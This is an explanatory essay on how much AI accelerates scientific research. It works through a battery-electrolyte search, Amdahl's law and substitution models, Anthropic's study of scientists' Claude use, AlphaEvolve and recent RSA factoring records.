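# How far AI can accelerate scientific research, and which kinds of research it speeds up

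## What it means to speed up research

Scientific research means finding out something nobody yet knows and establishing that it is right. AI systems now help with most of that work. They search the literature, write analysis code, replace slow simulations, choose the next laboratory experiment and prove theorems. Research acceleration is the number of results researchers produce per year with this help, divided by the number the same people would produce on the same budget without it.

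How large is that factor in different kinds of research, and what limits it? What happens to science and its risks if AI systems go from helping researchers to making discoveries without them?

Both questions depend on what "faster" means and on what counts as a result. It helps to have a real project in view.

### A search for a battery material

A battery has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a material that lets charged atoms (ions) through. In today's lithium-ion batteries, the electrolyte is a flammable liquid. A solid one would be safer and could allow batteries to hold more energy, but a usable solid is hard to find. It has to carry ions quickly, block electrons, stay stable in contact with both electrodes, hold together mechanically and be practical to manufacture. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong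 and colleagues, 2026) reports that no known family of materials meets all these requirements.

Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to search for a new material. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search in enough detail to follow each step.

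A project like this starts with reading, which is slow in this field. A conductivity figure means little without the temperature, the density of the sample and the pressure on it, and Cheng and colleagues complain that papers often omit these details. Papers also rarely report failed attempts. The team then had to choose a question, and decided to look for solids that conduct lithium and are made from elements on a list of 54.

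The team then generated 32.6 million candidate materials by swapping elements in and out of known crystal structures. They filtered these in stages, running the quickest calculations first. They used an AI model to estimate which candidates would be stable, and 589,609 passed. Further filters removed materials that would conduct electrons or break down at battery voltages. Slower, physics-based simulations then checked the remaining candidates, and a last round removed any that were too expensive, too stiff or too heavy. This left 23, of which 18 had compositions nobody had reported before. The whole computation took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines. However, one of the filters was so strict that most of the electrolytes already known to work would have failed it.

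To gather data in the laboratory, by contrast, the chemists weighed out powders, ground them with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into pellets, sealed the pellets in quartz and baked them for five hours. They tried to make four materials. Three attempts produced the same known compound, and the fourth produced the intended chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium.

Simulation had predicted that this fourth material would have a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature. During analysis, the team measured 0.0022 at 100 °C. That is about fifty times lower, even though the higher temperature should have raised the conductivity, since ions move more easily in a hot solid.

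The remaining steps are checking the result and writing it up. PNNL's chemists checked the material by building a working battery with it, which took about six months from synthesis, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*. PNNL (2024) says everything after the simulated candidates arrived took less than nine months, and that the compound needs more work before it can compete with published benchmarks.

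The 80 hours of computation were about one percent of the nine months, so instantaneous computation would have produced the battery only about three days sooner. The AI's contribution was larger than that, because the screening decided which materials reached the bench, and no group could have examined 32 million candidates by hand. PNNL calls nine months "a blink of an eye compared with traditional methods", and perhaps it is. But nobody ran a traditional search for comparison, so we can't tell how much the AI sped up the work.

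Other fields divide research into different steps. For biomedicine, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) lists nine, including ethics approval and peer review. All of them are work with information except running the experiment, which is physical.

### Four meanings of "faster"

People who say that AI makes research faster may mean that a task takes less time, that each researcher finishes more projects, that a result arrives sooner, or that knowledge advances more quickly, and one can happen without the others.

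Time on a task is the easiest to measure and produces the most impressive numbers. In one example that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected, a literature system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each. Human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours, so the task speedup is 75 to 300. In another, a robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, a speedup of 1.7. The PaperQA2 figure is less reliable because it compares a machine's running time with people's own estimates of their hours. A task speedup can also be less than one. Ntampaka et al. (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, warn that on some tasks current models may waste more time than they save.

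The example of an invented battery researcher shows how the meanings differ. Each project needs 20 weeks of the researcher's own work, including four weeks of reading, and then 30 weeks in which test cells charge and discharge unattended on a rack. The researcher starts the next project while the cells run. There are always enough racks, and a working year has 50 weeks.

| | Own work per project | Unattended testing | Start to result | Projects per year |
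|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 weeks | 30 weeks | 50 weeks | 2.5 |
| AI makes reading four times faster | 17 weeks | 30 weeks | 47 weeks | 2.9 |
| AI halves all of the researcher's own work | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 40 weeks | 5 |
| AI cuts testing to one week | 20 weeks | 1 week | 21 weeks | 2.5 |

Reading four times as fast gets the result 6% sooner. Halving the researcher's own work doubles the number of projects they finish, but each result arrives only 20% sooner. Cutting the testing gets each result out in less than half the time, but the researcher doesn't finish any more projects.

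The last row has a close parallel in battery testing. A full battery life test requires about 1,000 charge-discharge cycles and can take from a few months to years. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026) describes a system that needs about 50 cycles to predict when a cell will drop below 90% of its design capacity. Its developers estimate that this takes 2% of the usual time.

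Calendar time matters more than projects per year when projects build on each other. Suppose each of five projects needs the result of the one before. Without AI, the five take 250 weeks. Halving the researcher's work brings that down to 200, while shortening the testing brings it down to 105. If the projects are independent, projects per year matters more, and halving the researcher's work helps more than shortening the testing.

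No column in the table measures progress in knowledge. Suppose one project in five yields an electrolyte good enough for other groups to build on. At 2.5 projects a year, that is one every two years. Then AI doubles the number of projects, but the additional ones are mostly small variations, and the share that yield a good electrolyte drops to one in ten. The researcher publishes twice as much, but the field still gets one good electrolyte every two years.

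AI can also help researchers learn far more from each test without increasing the number of projects or papers. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery*, had 720 possible electrolyte recipes and only 32 channels for testing cells. Changing a single ingredient could abruptly change how long a cell lasted, so intuition was a poor guide. They let a model choose which recipes to test, fed the results back into it, and repeated this for three rounds. With 4.4% of the testing needed for a thorough search of all 720, they found recipes that made their test cells last three times as long.

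Anyone who reports a speedup should specify what sped up. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, count at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and conclude that they do not move together; for example, the number of papers has risen without a matching rise in novelty.

### Specialised models, assistants and agents

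Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* distinguishes three kinds of AI used in research: models that predict from scientific data, systems that assist scientists, and systems that make discoveries with little guidance.

A specialised model learns from one kind of scientific data to make one kind of prediction. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The stability filter in the battery search was another. It learned from data on about 118,000 materials in a public database, and it can only estimate the energies and forces in an arrangement of atoms.

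A language model is a general system trained on text and code, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. As an assistant, it does a task for a researcher and returns the result. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues report in *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) that a team at Google DeepMind used Gemini to find the relevant papers in a collection of 200,000 and extract specific data from them within a day. However, Cheng and colleagues caution that a language model may extract a plausible but wrong value from a paper on electrolytes if the paper doesn't define its units or measurement conditions.

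An agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps with tools, with little or no human direction. ChemAgents, which Stanford HAI lists among the agents of 2025, uses the language model Llama to run a robotic chemistry platform that makes compounds and then optimises them. An agent's tools can include specialised models, so the categories overlap. Agents are still distinct because their errors may pass straight into their own next step, whereas a researcher has a chance to catch an assistant's error before acting on it.

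### Four kinds of research and how each verifies a result

A candidate material is a proposal, and it becomes a result once someone verifies that the proposal is correct. The work needed to verify a proposal depends on the kind of research.

Iterative development means making many small changes to something that already works, and keeping the ones that help. Examples include making a simulation program run faster and refining a data analysis. A computer can test, perhaps in seconds, whether the new version gives correct answers and does better than the old one on cases that nobody used to tune it.

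Modelling means building a mathematical or computer description of a system to predict what the system will do. A model passes when its predictions match measurements that weren't used to build it. The simulated conductivity in the battery search failed this test, differing from the measured conductivity by a factor of fifty or more. Whether a model passes also depends on how accuracy is scored. Griffin and colleagues describe how weather models can do well on some accuracy measures by being vague, because a forecast of rain somewhere in a wide region loses fewer points than one that places a storm slightly off its true position.

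In prototyping, researchers make a first working version of a material or a device. Only a physical test can show that it performs and keeps performing, and much of the time goes into these tests. "Each experiment takes up to weeks, months to get data points," a battery researcher at the University of Chicago told UChicago PME, the university's school of molecular engineering. The researcher's group began searching a million possible electrolytes with 58 data points. It tested an AI model's suggestions in real batteries, fed the measurements back into the model, and ended up with four new solvents that rival the best existing ones.

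Fundamental discovery establishes a new fact, explanation or theorem. One example would be explaining why ions move easily through one crystal but barely at all through a similar one. A theorem needs a proof in which every step is valid, which a program called a proof checker can confirm. A claim about nature needs experiments that other groups can repeat, and a claim that a drug works needs trials in patients, which take years.

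AI can quickly generate candidates for all four kinds. Verifying them takes anywhere from seconds of computing to years of clinical work, and Stanford HAI finds that in multiple fields AI can propose more than scientists can feasibly test.

### The trend that AI works against

Research productivity seems to be falling, and any acceleration from AI has to work against that trend. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, it finds that the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. By the time the paper was written, sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers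 as in the early 1970s. AI would therefore have to make each chip researcher more than 18 times as productive just to return to the research productivity of the early 1970s.

Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show. The dispute is over whether the data show anything about ideas. Bloom and colleagues measure growth (in chip density, crop yields or economic output) and infer ideas from it. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead counted patents for all US firms over 45 years. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that research spending and growth had diverged, with spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Yet patents per research dollar rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research later obtained about 2.6%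 more patents; by the 2010s the figure was 4.8%. Firms with more patents also continued to grow faster. On this account, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth down.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since many ideas are never patented. The disagreement still affects what to expect of AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a tool that makes researchers more productive directly counters the decline. But if Fort and colleagues are right, ideas were already coming at a good rate before AI, and more ideas may do little for growth until whatever is limiting it eases.

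## How faster steps add up to a faster project

To counteract the fall in research productivity, AI has to speed up whole projects, but a project usually speeds up much less than the step AI improves most. The difference depends mainly on how much of the work AI leaves untouched. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about programs that run on many processors at once. Economists have since built a more flexible version of his argument for research.

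### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can speed up 60 of them. If AI does those 60 hours of work ten times as fast, they shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 hours, a speedup of 2.2. If AI does that work instantly, the other 40 hours remain and the speedup is 2.5.

In general, let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up and s the speedup on that share. The untouched work still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the rest takes p/s. The speedup of the whole project is the old time divided by the new:

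S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches 0 and S approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is 2.5 when p = 0.6 and 25 when p = 0.96.

If AI can speed up 60% of the working time (p = 0.6), making those tasks ten times faster already delivers most of the possible gain, so further improvement on them achieves little. At p = 0.96, a tenfold speedup of the tasks makes the whole project 7.4 times faster and a hundredfold speedup makes it 20 times faster, so better AI continues to help. Forecasts at this level are also sensitive to small errors in p. If AI can't speed up 6 hours in 100 rather than 4, the limit drops from 25 to 17, and few people know how they spend their working time to within two hours in a hundred.

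The speedup also depends on whether p is a share of working hours or of calendar time. Each of the hypothetical battery researcher's projects takes 20 weeks of work and 30 weeks of unattended testing. An AI that did all the work instantly would cut the time to each result from 50 weeks to 30, a speedup of only 1.7 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project has a fixed list of steps and a fixed amount of each. That suits a computer program, but a laboratory can change both. If simulation becomes faster, the chemists can simulate more and test less, much as Hong, Wang and colleagues used a model to avoid most of their electrolyte tests.

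### Substituting one kind of work for another

Economists describe this flexibility with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into output. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks and takes the rate of progress to be proportional to a kind of average over them:

rate of progress ∝ [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks j]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

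Here r(j) is the output of task j, and θ (theta) sets the type of average. With θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, and an enormous gain on one task would raise the overall result. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values dominate. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the minimum, where only the weakest task counts.

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − θ), is a more intuitive measure of the same thing. If the elasticity is 0.5 and desk work becomes 1% cheaper relative to bench work, a laboratory that wants the most progress for its money will use about 0.5% more desk work per hour of bench work. If the elasticity is zero, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, and Amdahl's law applies.

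The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows how many times more progress a laboratory makes on the same budget if AI takes over 60% of the work and the laboratory spends the savings where they help most.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI at a tenth of the human cost | AI free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 4.0 | no limit |

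The 6.25 has two parts. Suppose at first that everyone at the bench carries on as before. With free desk work, the laboratory can plan, simulate and analyse as much as it likes around every experiment, and at an elasticity of 0.5 this makes each bench hour 2.5 times as productive. Then the people whom AI has freed from their desks move to the bench. Bench hours rise from 40 to 100, which is another factor of 2.5. With fixed proportions, the laboratory gets only the gain from the extra bench hours, because no amount of planning reduces the experiments that each result needs. (Benjamin Jones equates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, since both use a harmonic mean. The two agree if nobody changes tasks.)

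For the elasticity in real research, Benjamin Jones relies on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. However, that study looked at variation in the people on a team, so applying the number to AI is an extrapolation. As a rougher check, Jones notes that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. This suggests that θ is well below zero, at least in economics.

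Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the same logic to the whole economy in their "weak links" model. Automation spreads gradually, and the tasks that people still perform limit total output because they improve slowly. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's summary of the model in *AI in Science* (2026), output is only 4% above its ordinary growth path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. In a related paper, Jones finds that unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%, the same figure that Amdahl's law gives with p = 1/3.

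Weak links don't rule out a few years of very fast growth. A one-off gain of 50%, spread over four years, is more than 10% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

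For research, Benjamin Jones distinguishes between AI that gets better at what machines already do and AI that takes over work from people. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If θ is −1 and all the machines this money buys became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of them, leaving telescopes and centrifuges as they are, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. An unlimited superintelligence that could do a quarter of the tasks people now perform would make progress at most 4 times as fast, while one that could do 90% of them might make it 225 times as fast. Even a superintelligence would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast.

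Agrawal and colleagues get a different result by multiplying the productivity of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Under this formula, a tenfold gain in design alone makes science ten times as productive, even if testing is no faster. They warn that any stage can become a bottleneck, and a stage that works half as well does halve the total, but gains in other stages can make up for it. The formula behaves like an elasticity of one, for which the table shows no limit. Part of the disagreement about AI and science is therefore about how well more of one kind of work makes up for too little of another, which better AI benchmarks won't settle.

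### What scientists use Claude for

The other unknown is the share of work that AI can take over. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (5 November 2026) tries to estimate it from records of how researchers use the company's language model. Its lead authors are Benjamin Jones, Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff.

Park (2026) describes the method in detail in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study. The sample was 207,049 research sessions on individual subscription plans between 2 August and 30 September 2026. Of these, 128,914 came from Claude's general apps and 78,135 from Claude Code, its programming agent. A language model read each session and labelled it with a field and with one of 7,262 research tasks. To protect privacy, the team kept only the labels. The tasks come from SciNet, a database that Althoff and Cristian Alamos built with the help of language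 models. SciNet also estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task.

The classifier's labels are rough. On 5,000 artificial sessions with known answers, it identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the task 69% of the time. Task accuracy fell to 64% when the team excluded the half of the sessions in which the label's wording appeared in the conversation. The broad patterns are more reliable, since the main correlations moved by no more than 0.04 when the team kept only sessions the classifier had labelled with confidence.

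| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also asked 528 scientists which activities matter most to research results. They ranked ideas and hypotheses first and gathering data second. These two activities take 36% of research time but account for only 16% of Claude sessions and 14% of Claude Code sessions. So Claude gets the least use, relative to the time involved, in the work scientists consider most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. Mathematicians might rank gathering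 data lower.

The company suggests several reasons for the mismatch: gathering data often means physical work, ideas may come up in sessions that the classifier labelled as something else, and some scientists prefer to develop their own ideas or think current AI isn't good at developing them. A parallel study at OpenAI supports the explanation about labels. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When these scientists were exploring a new direction, they often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Those with a specific research question in mind typically brought the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinement. A classifier that allows one label per session could easily miss both kinds of help with ideas.

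Sessions are also a poor measure of work, because one may be a quick question about a formula while another replaces a day of programming. The table shows what scientists use Claude for, but not how many hours they saved.

To estimate what AI could do if everyone used it, Anthropic rated every task by having a language model compare pairs of research steps and judge which one AI handles better. It then converted the wins and losses into scores, as in chess. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying mixtures and doing fieldwork, hardly appeared. The ratings are weak evidence by themselves because they are a language model's opinion of what language models do well, but they agree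 with scientists' choices about which tasks to use Claude for.

The ratings correlate most strongly with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many times and gets feedback on each attempt. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports a correlation of 0.78, and of −0.57 with hands-on work. The difference in use between fields fits this pattern. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but computer science accounts for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code. Chemistry and medicine each account for a smaller share of sessions than of researchers.

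### Three scenarios for research output

Anthropic then combined the ratings with an economic model. Park stresses that the study presents the results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts. 新智元 gives the assumptions and the figures for each field.

In the model, a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent costs $30 an hour. The agent does an hour of the researcher's work in 0.2 hours, so $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour.

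| Field | Present AI, fully adopted | AI does 75% of the work that isn't hands-on | AI does all the work that isn't hands-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | nearly 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

Scientists in the survey rated present AI's possible role in a task on a five-step scale from none to full automation. Anthropic converted the steps into 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the hours and used the capability ratings to extend the answers to other tasks. By this estimate, AI could take over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. Research output would about double in statistics and computer science, but would rise by a factor of 1.36 in anthropology and 1.35 in the arts. These last two fields involve little laboratory work but a lot of interpretation that is hard to train a model on.

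With s = 95/6, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.34 if AI takes over 27% of the hours and 1.95 if it takes over 52%, which is almost exactly the range Anthropic reports. At this stage AI does part of most tasks and people still have to do the rest, which leaves little room to replace one task with another.

With 75% automation of the work that isn't hands-on, the gains differ widely by field. Computer science gains a factor of nearly 8, economics about 6, and laboratory and medical fields 2 to 3. The computer science figure is surprisingly high, because if AI did exactly 75% of the work in that field, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 4, and an elasticity of 0.5 with AI at $6 would give about 5. The 75% is probably an average over all fields, and computer science has a larger than average share of tasks that AI does well.

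Fully automating everything that isn't hands-on brings most desk-based fields, including economics, mathematics, psychology and even the arts, to the same factor of 15 to 16 as statistics. The price of AI sets this ceiling. If AI does everything, work that used to cost $95 costs $6, so the same budget buys 95/6, or 15.8, times as much work. If AI became half as expensive, the ceiling would be about 32. A cleverer AI would raise it only by needing less time for each hour of human work, or by choosing better projects, which isn't in the model.

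In biology, chemistry and materials science, people have to do about 40% of the work by hand, so p = 0.6. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup is then at most 2.5 even when AI is free, and only 2.3 when it costs $6. Anthropic still estimates 3 to 4, because its model lets researchers use cheap AI to plan each experiment more carefully and get more out of the data, so each result needs less bench work. With the same 40% and $6, and the elasticity of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones takes for the median field, the formula gives 3.3. The range of 3 to 4 corresponds to elasticities between about 0.4 and 0.7.

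Cheaper AI would help these fields much less. Halving its price would double the gain in statistics but raise the gain in chemistry only from 3.3 to 3.9.

新智元 puts the hands-on share at about 4% in most fields, which doesn't quite fit a gain of 15. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 4% share lowers the gain to 12.6, and a field can reach 15 only if its hands-on share is about 1% or less. A share that low is plausible for statistics but harder to believe for psychology, where researchers usually have to recruit participants.

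Of the scientists surveyed, 38% said AI already matches top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to by 2030. Fewer expected AI to be able to carry out a whole project independently: 40% by 2030 and 64% by 2035. Most respondents were already keen users of AI, so scientists in general may be more doubtful.

### What the scenarios leave out

The $6 covers only the agent's running time. If a researcher spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, that adds $9.50, and the ceiling falls from 16 to about 6. Some checking is certainly needed. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. Undetected errors could cost more than the checking if a group spends months on laboratory work based on a faulty analysis.

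The model includes the costs of researchers and AI but omits what laboratories pay for buildings, instruments and materials. Suppose these take a third of the budget, the average for research and development as a whole, and AI does all the remaining work for $6 per hour of human work replaced. At an elasticity of 0.5, research then speeds up by a factor of about 4. A statistics department owns little equipment, so the correction matters mainly for laboratory sciences, whose estimates are already the lowest.

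A model based on working hours and dollars also leaves out calendar time. Thirty weeks of unattended battery testing is counted as nearly free, so output per dollar in chemistry could triple while each result still took most of a year.

The study also leaves out teaching, reviewing and other non-research tasks, which SciNet puts at 63.4% of researchers' time, and this makes the scenarios too cautious. Universities might respond to any time AI saves on these tasks by giving researchers more students. But if AI halved this work and researchers spent the freed hours on research, their research time would nearly double, even if AI didn't speed up any experiments.

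Anthropic sells the product whose effects it is estimating, and language models supplied the task list, the labels and the capability ratings. The dependence on language models probably matters more than the commercial interest, because errors they share could affect every stage of the calculation. The study also has no data on finished research. It offers good evidence about which tasks scientists give Claude, but the factors of 2, 4 and 16 follow from the assumed costs, hours and elasticity.

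### Is there a limit on human insight?

Anthropic's most ambitious scenario assumes that AI can do all the thinking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that people will still do part of it, and that this will limit the gain even in research that needs no laboratory work.

Liang treats a task as a long sequence of decisions. In a fraction ν (nu) of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces. All four kinds of effort grow in proportion to the task's length, and a better agent can only reduce the effort per decision.

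This is Amdahl's law with ν in place of 1 − p. If one decision in ten is novel, people can't get more than ten times as much done. Adding more agents doesn't help, because each insight depends on the previous one. Liang considers this compatible with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI will compress a century of biology into five to ten years.

Under Liang's assumptions, the full tenfold gain would require an almost perfect agent. In a simulation with ν = 0.1, the agent got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. People spent 0.38 units of effort per decision, more than half of it on correcting errors. If a person working alone spends one unit per decision, the gain is only a factor of 2.7. With ν = 0.8, the effort rose to 2 units, so the person would have done better without the agent. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100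 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The novel share may not stay with people. Liang defines it as what the agent can't predict, so it shrinks as agents learn more. Liang concedes that an agent able to learn during a task could break the proportional relationship, and calls this the most likely way for the argument to fail.

The definition also fits research badly because it concerns what the person wants, and in research the person often doesn't know the answer either. A chemist who asks for a solid electrolyte with high conductivity doesn't have a particular crystal in mind. If a reliable test can separate good candidates from bad ones, the agent doesn't have to guess the chemist's preferences at each step. Liang allows for this with a formula in which automatic checking lets an agent correct 80% of its novel decisions by itself. With ν = 0.1, the gain is about 6 if nothing can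 be checked automatically and 25 if everything can. The 80% is an assumption too, and a higher figure would raise the limit.

Scientists are already handing over some of this work. Liao and colleagues observed scientists asking AI for research directions, and in Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time. These findings don't establish that the AI's proposals were good. Agrawal and colleagues work on the assumption that human judgment will remain hard to replace for perhaps ten years, especially where data are scarce, but they don't rule out that AI will acquire it.

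Liang's argument is most convincing when people direct the research and only people can assess the results. Liang explicitly excludes an agent that pursues its own goals, because nobody needs to specify anything for it. If AI also chooses the questions, the tenfold limit disappears, and the remaining limits are the price of AI, hands-on work and the time that experiments take.

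## Iterative development: code, data analysis and automated search

Two of those limits, hands-on work and the time experiments take, matter much less in iterative development, because a computer can test each change.

Suppose a researcher wants to speed up a program that simulates ions moving through a crystal. The work is a loop:

1. Propose a change, such as ignoring pairs of atoms that are too far apart to affect each other.
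2. Run the changed program on ten small crystals for which the right answers are known.
3. Score it. If any answer is off by more than 0.1%, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the time saved.
4. Keep the change if it beats the best score so far, and discard it if not.
5. Repeat, starting from the best version.

A programmer might need an hour to write each change, and the test might take a minute. If a language model writes the change in a minute, a cycle takes 2 minutes instead of 61, and the programmer can try about 30 times as many changes. But if the test takes ten hours, the same model allows only about 10% more. The gain also depends on how often the model's changes help. If one in ten of the programmer's changes helps but only one in 300 of the model's does, trying 30 times as many changes yields no more improvements than before.

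### When the loop optimises the wrong score

A fast score that takes little compute is useful only if bad programs can't score well. Suppose 5 out of 100 battery cells fail early, and a researcher wants a program that identifies them. The score is the percentage of cells the program labels correctly. The current version catches four of the five bad cells and wrongly flags six good ones, so it scores 93%. The loop then tries a version that labels every cell good. This version misses all five bad cells but makes no other mistakes, so it scores 95% and the loop keeps it. If each missed bad cell counted as ten mistakes, the first version would have 16 mistakes and the second 50, so the loop would keep the first.

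Even a sensible score misleads if the loop uses the same test cases too often. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random which of 100 cells are bad, and half of the cells are. A typical program gets about 50 right, but the best of the thousand gets about 66. On 100 new cells, that program would get only about 50 right. The problem is worse when runs take little compute, because the loop can try more programs, which raises the best score expected from luck alone.

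### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, applies this loop to a population of programs. As *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes, the user supplies a first version of the program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The language model receives a prompt containing several earlier programs with their scores, and returns blocks of code to swap in. A database stores the results and keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

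The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because the evaluator filters out whatever doesn't work. A better model still helps, since it needs fewer attempts. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, used small language models. It needed millions of proposals and a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so each test can use around 100 hours of computing. However, when changes build on each other, their tests have to run in sequence. Testing fifteen successive changes, the number that went into one of AlphaEvolve's programs, would take about nine weeks at 100 hours each, or 15 hours if 100 machines could split each test evenly.

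AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The evolved programs search by numerical approximation, and an almost correct method is useless, so the evaluator rounded each number in a proposed method to the nearest integer or half-integer.

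The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems that involve finding an object with the best possible properties. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

By May 2026, the system was being used well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a model for correcting DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In two days, it also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, while earlier work had taken people months. The software company Schrödinger used it to make models of the forces between atoms run about four times as fast. Google DeepMind selected these successes and doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

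Other groups have built open versions of the same idea. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's models.

People still have to write the evaluator, and that can be slow. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Comparing two days with several months could therefore be misleading if it leaves out the time people spent on the set-up. Novikov and colleagues also exclude problems that need manual experiments, since the loop can't run until someone has done them.

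### Two factoring records in 16 days

Agents can also run the loop on software that other people wrote. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number that is the product of two primes. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers. Anyone can check an answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two primes, and there is no way to cheat.

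The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. Eric Lu broke it by factoring an 862-bit number, which PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) dates to 3 September 2026. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes both projects. Lu used Devin, an agent made by Lu's employer, Cognition, and Weis used Claude. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and both calculations ran on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

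The standard formula for the running time of the best published method implies that going from 829 to 862 bits takes about 2.6 times as much computation. Going on to 896 takes another factor of 2.6, which makes it almost seven times as hard as 829. If chips doubled in power every two years, they would have become almost ten times as powerful since the 2020 record. So the computing power for both records was probably available already, but nobody had done the tedious work of adapting the software. The agents made that work easy enough for two companies to do it within a month. We can't turn this into a speedup without an estimate of how long programmers would have needed.

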